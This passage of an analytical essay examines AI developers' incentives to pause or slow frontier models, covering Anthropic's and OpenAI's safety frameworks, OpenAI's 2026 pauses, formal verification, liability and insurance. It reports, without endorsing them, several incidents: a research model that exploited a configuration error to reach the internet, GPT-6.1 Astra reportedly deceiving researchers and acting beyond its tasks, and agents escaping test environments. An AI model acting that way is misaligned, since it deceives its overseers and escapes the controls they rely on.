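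The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

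- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

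The commitment for a leader resembles the behavior of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which uses up its lead on safety. None of the three covers a careless competitor close behind, the case that matters most for the drift argument. Anthropic writes that it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, and that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

Whether Anthropic was sensible to abandon its commitment to a pause depends on how rivals would respond to one. If they would carry on, pausing gives them the lead, but if some would follow, abandoning the commitment removes a reason for them to stop. Every developer can reason as Anthropic does, so all of them may continue even if each would prefer that everybody stopped. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company has basically given up hard commitments and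 now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to itself.

OpenAI added a narrower clause in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

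The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because each release changes the baseline for the next one. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 10%, and every developer considered that increase too small to matter, the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted a probability target. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with high-risk capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and its leadership can approve or reject the advice of its internal safety group. Anthropic asks for a strong argument. It also publishes reports on the overall risk from its models, so readers can at least see its reasoning, and aims to have outsiders review the reports. But readers cannot work out from either company's document how likely a disaster may be before the company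 has to stop.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives one reason for the lack of numbers. It calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before a company continues a certain type of frontier training run. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration, and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft engineer can multiply the failure rates of two independent pumps to estimate the chance that both fail, but a model has no separate parts with known failure rates.

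### The releases OpenAI held back

Events at OpenAI in 2026 are the best evidence against the drift argument. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and in August it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

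OpenAI also held back a finished model, confirming on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks, and the company had expected it to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI therefore shelved a model that it had expected to do well on what buyers of agents measure.

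In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that stronger evidence requirements slow releases but give it more confidence to proceed. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of another OpenAI post, reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage.

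Withholding the successor probably cost OpenAI little, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and still had a leading product on sale. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that was behind its rivals and had nothing new to sell would have faced a harder choice. The evidence is mostly OpenAI's own account, and the tightening began only after a failure had become public. Concern for reputation seems to make a developer more careful only after people have seen the harm, so it offers little protection against a disaster that happens once.

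Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer.

Developers have since looked for ways to slow down together, which would remove the penalty for slowing down first. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match an Anthropic commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wanted a waiver from American antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate. That law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and a safety agreement can look much the same from outside. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls such agreement between the major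 labs rare and notes that other forces still push for acceleration.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed that all frontier developers accept limits on how far their systems may exceed human abilities. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The proposal does not specify the thresholds, so it is not yet a stated standard. It does suggest that OpenAI accepts part of the drift argument, since a company that expected to lose nothing by holding back alone would have less need for a shared rule.

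### The falling cost of proof

Guarantees have already become easier to produce for some software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which the model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Sometimes it first had to fix bugs it found. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

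This is a worst-case guarantee. The method works because the rules of a programming language fix what each instruction can do, so the list of possible outcomes is complete unless the hardware fails. It also works because a memory error has an exact definition.

When an agent reads email or browses the web, nobody can list everything that a web page might contain or that a stranger might do in response to a message, and no formula defines an email that the user will regret. A proof based on an approximate list does not cover outcomes missing from that list, just as the driver's strong plan does not cover a flat tire once the modeller has deleted it.

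Making proofs easier to produce can still help agents, because some agent designs rely on a small piece of ordinary code, such as CaMeL's interpreter or ROPE's final check. A bug in either would break the guarantee for every user, and a proof could rule out whole classes of bugs. A proof would not let an agent do the tasks its rules forbid, but developers might replace a broad rule with a more detailed and permissive one if they could easily check the detailed version.

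So the fourth premise holds for only some of the costs. Engineering costs are falling quickly, but the loss from forbidding useful actions falls only when somebody finds a better rule or a way to establish which information is trustworthy.

### Liability, insurance and large customers

Liability raises d, the share of the harm that a developer expects to pay. Under an American test from Judge Learned Hand, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. In the earlier example, the guarantee costs 10 cents and prevents 50 cents of expected harm, so a developer who left it out should pay for the damage.

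Under negligence law, the injured person has to show how likely the harm was, but the developer has most of the evidence. This can give the developer a reason not to measure the failure rate. Strict liability weakens this incentive because the producer pays for harm caused by a defective product, however careful it was. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 takes this approach, counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

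Liability is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million, but a developer with $100 billion in assets would have an expected payment of at most $100,000, or 1% of the harm. For the worst disasters, a regulator has to act before the agent is released, as the FAA does with aircraft.

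There is little evidence that liability already changes AI developers' behaviour. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. Such an order could bind OpenAI without establishing what standard its competitors have to meet.

Insurers are the most likely to reward a developer for stating a probability of harm, because they need one to set a premium. Suppose an insurer thinks an agent is equally likely to cause $50,000 of damage once in 100,000 tasks or once in 10,000. The fair premium is $2.75 per task. If the developer can show that the lower rate is correct, the premium drops to 50 cents. Showing this takes 300,000 trials, which at a dollar each would pay for themselves after about 133,000 tasks.

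The insurer also has to worry that a flaw shared by every copy could bring all its customers' claims at once if they all use the same agent. It may therefore refuse to cover the agent or charge far more, and evidence about each copy separately would not satisfy it.

Regulation can stop companies from competing on a standard by binding all of them to it, but so far it has mostly led them to publish documents. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It notes that OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Neither the Act nor the code contains a numerical limit like the FAA's.

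A large customer can set a maximum error rate without waiting for a law. A hospital group could require that an agent give a wrong dose in fewer than one in a million prescriptions, that an outside laboratory test this on the group's own records, and that the developer repeat the test after every update. A developer that had never measured its error rate could not bid. The requirement would not protect anyone outside the contract, such as a company the same agent might attack, because the hospital has no reason to pay for their safety.
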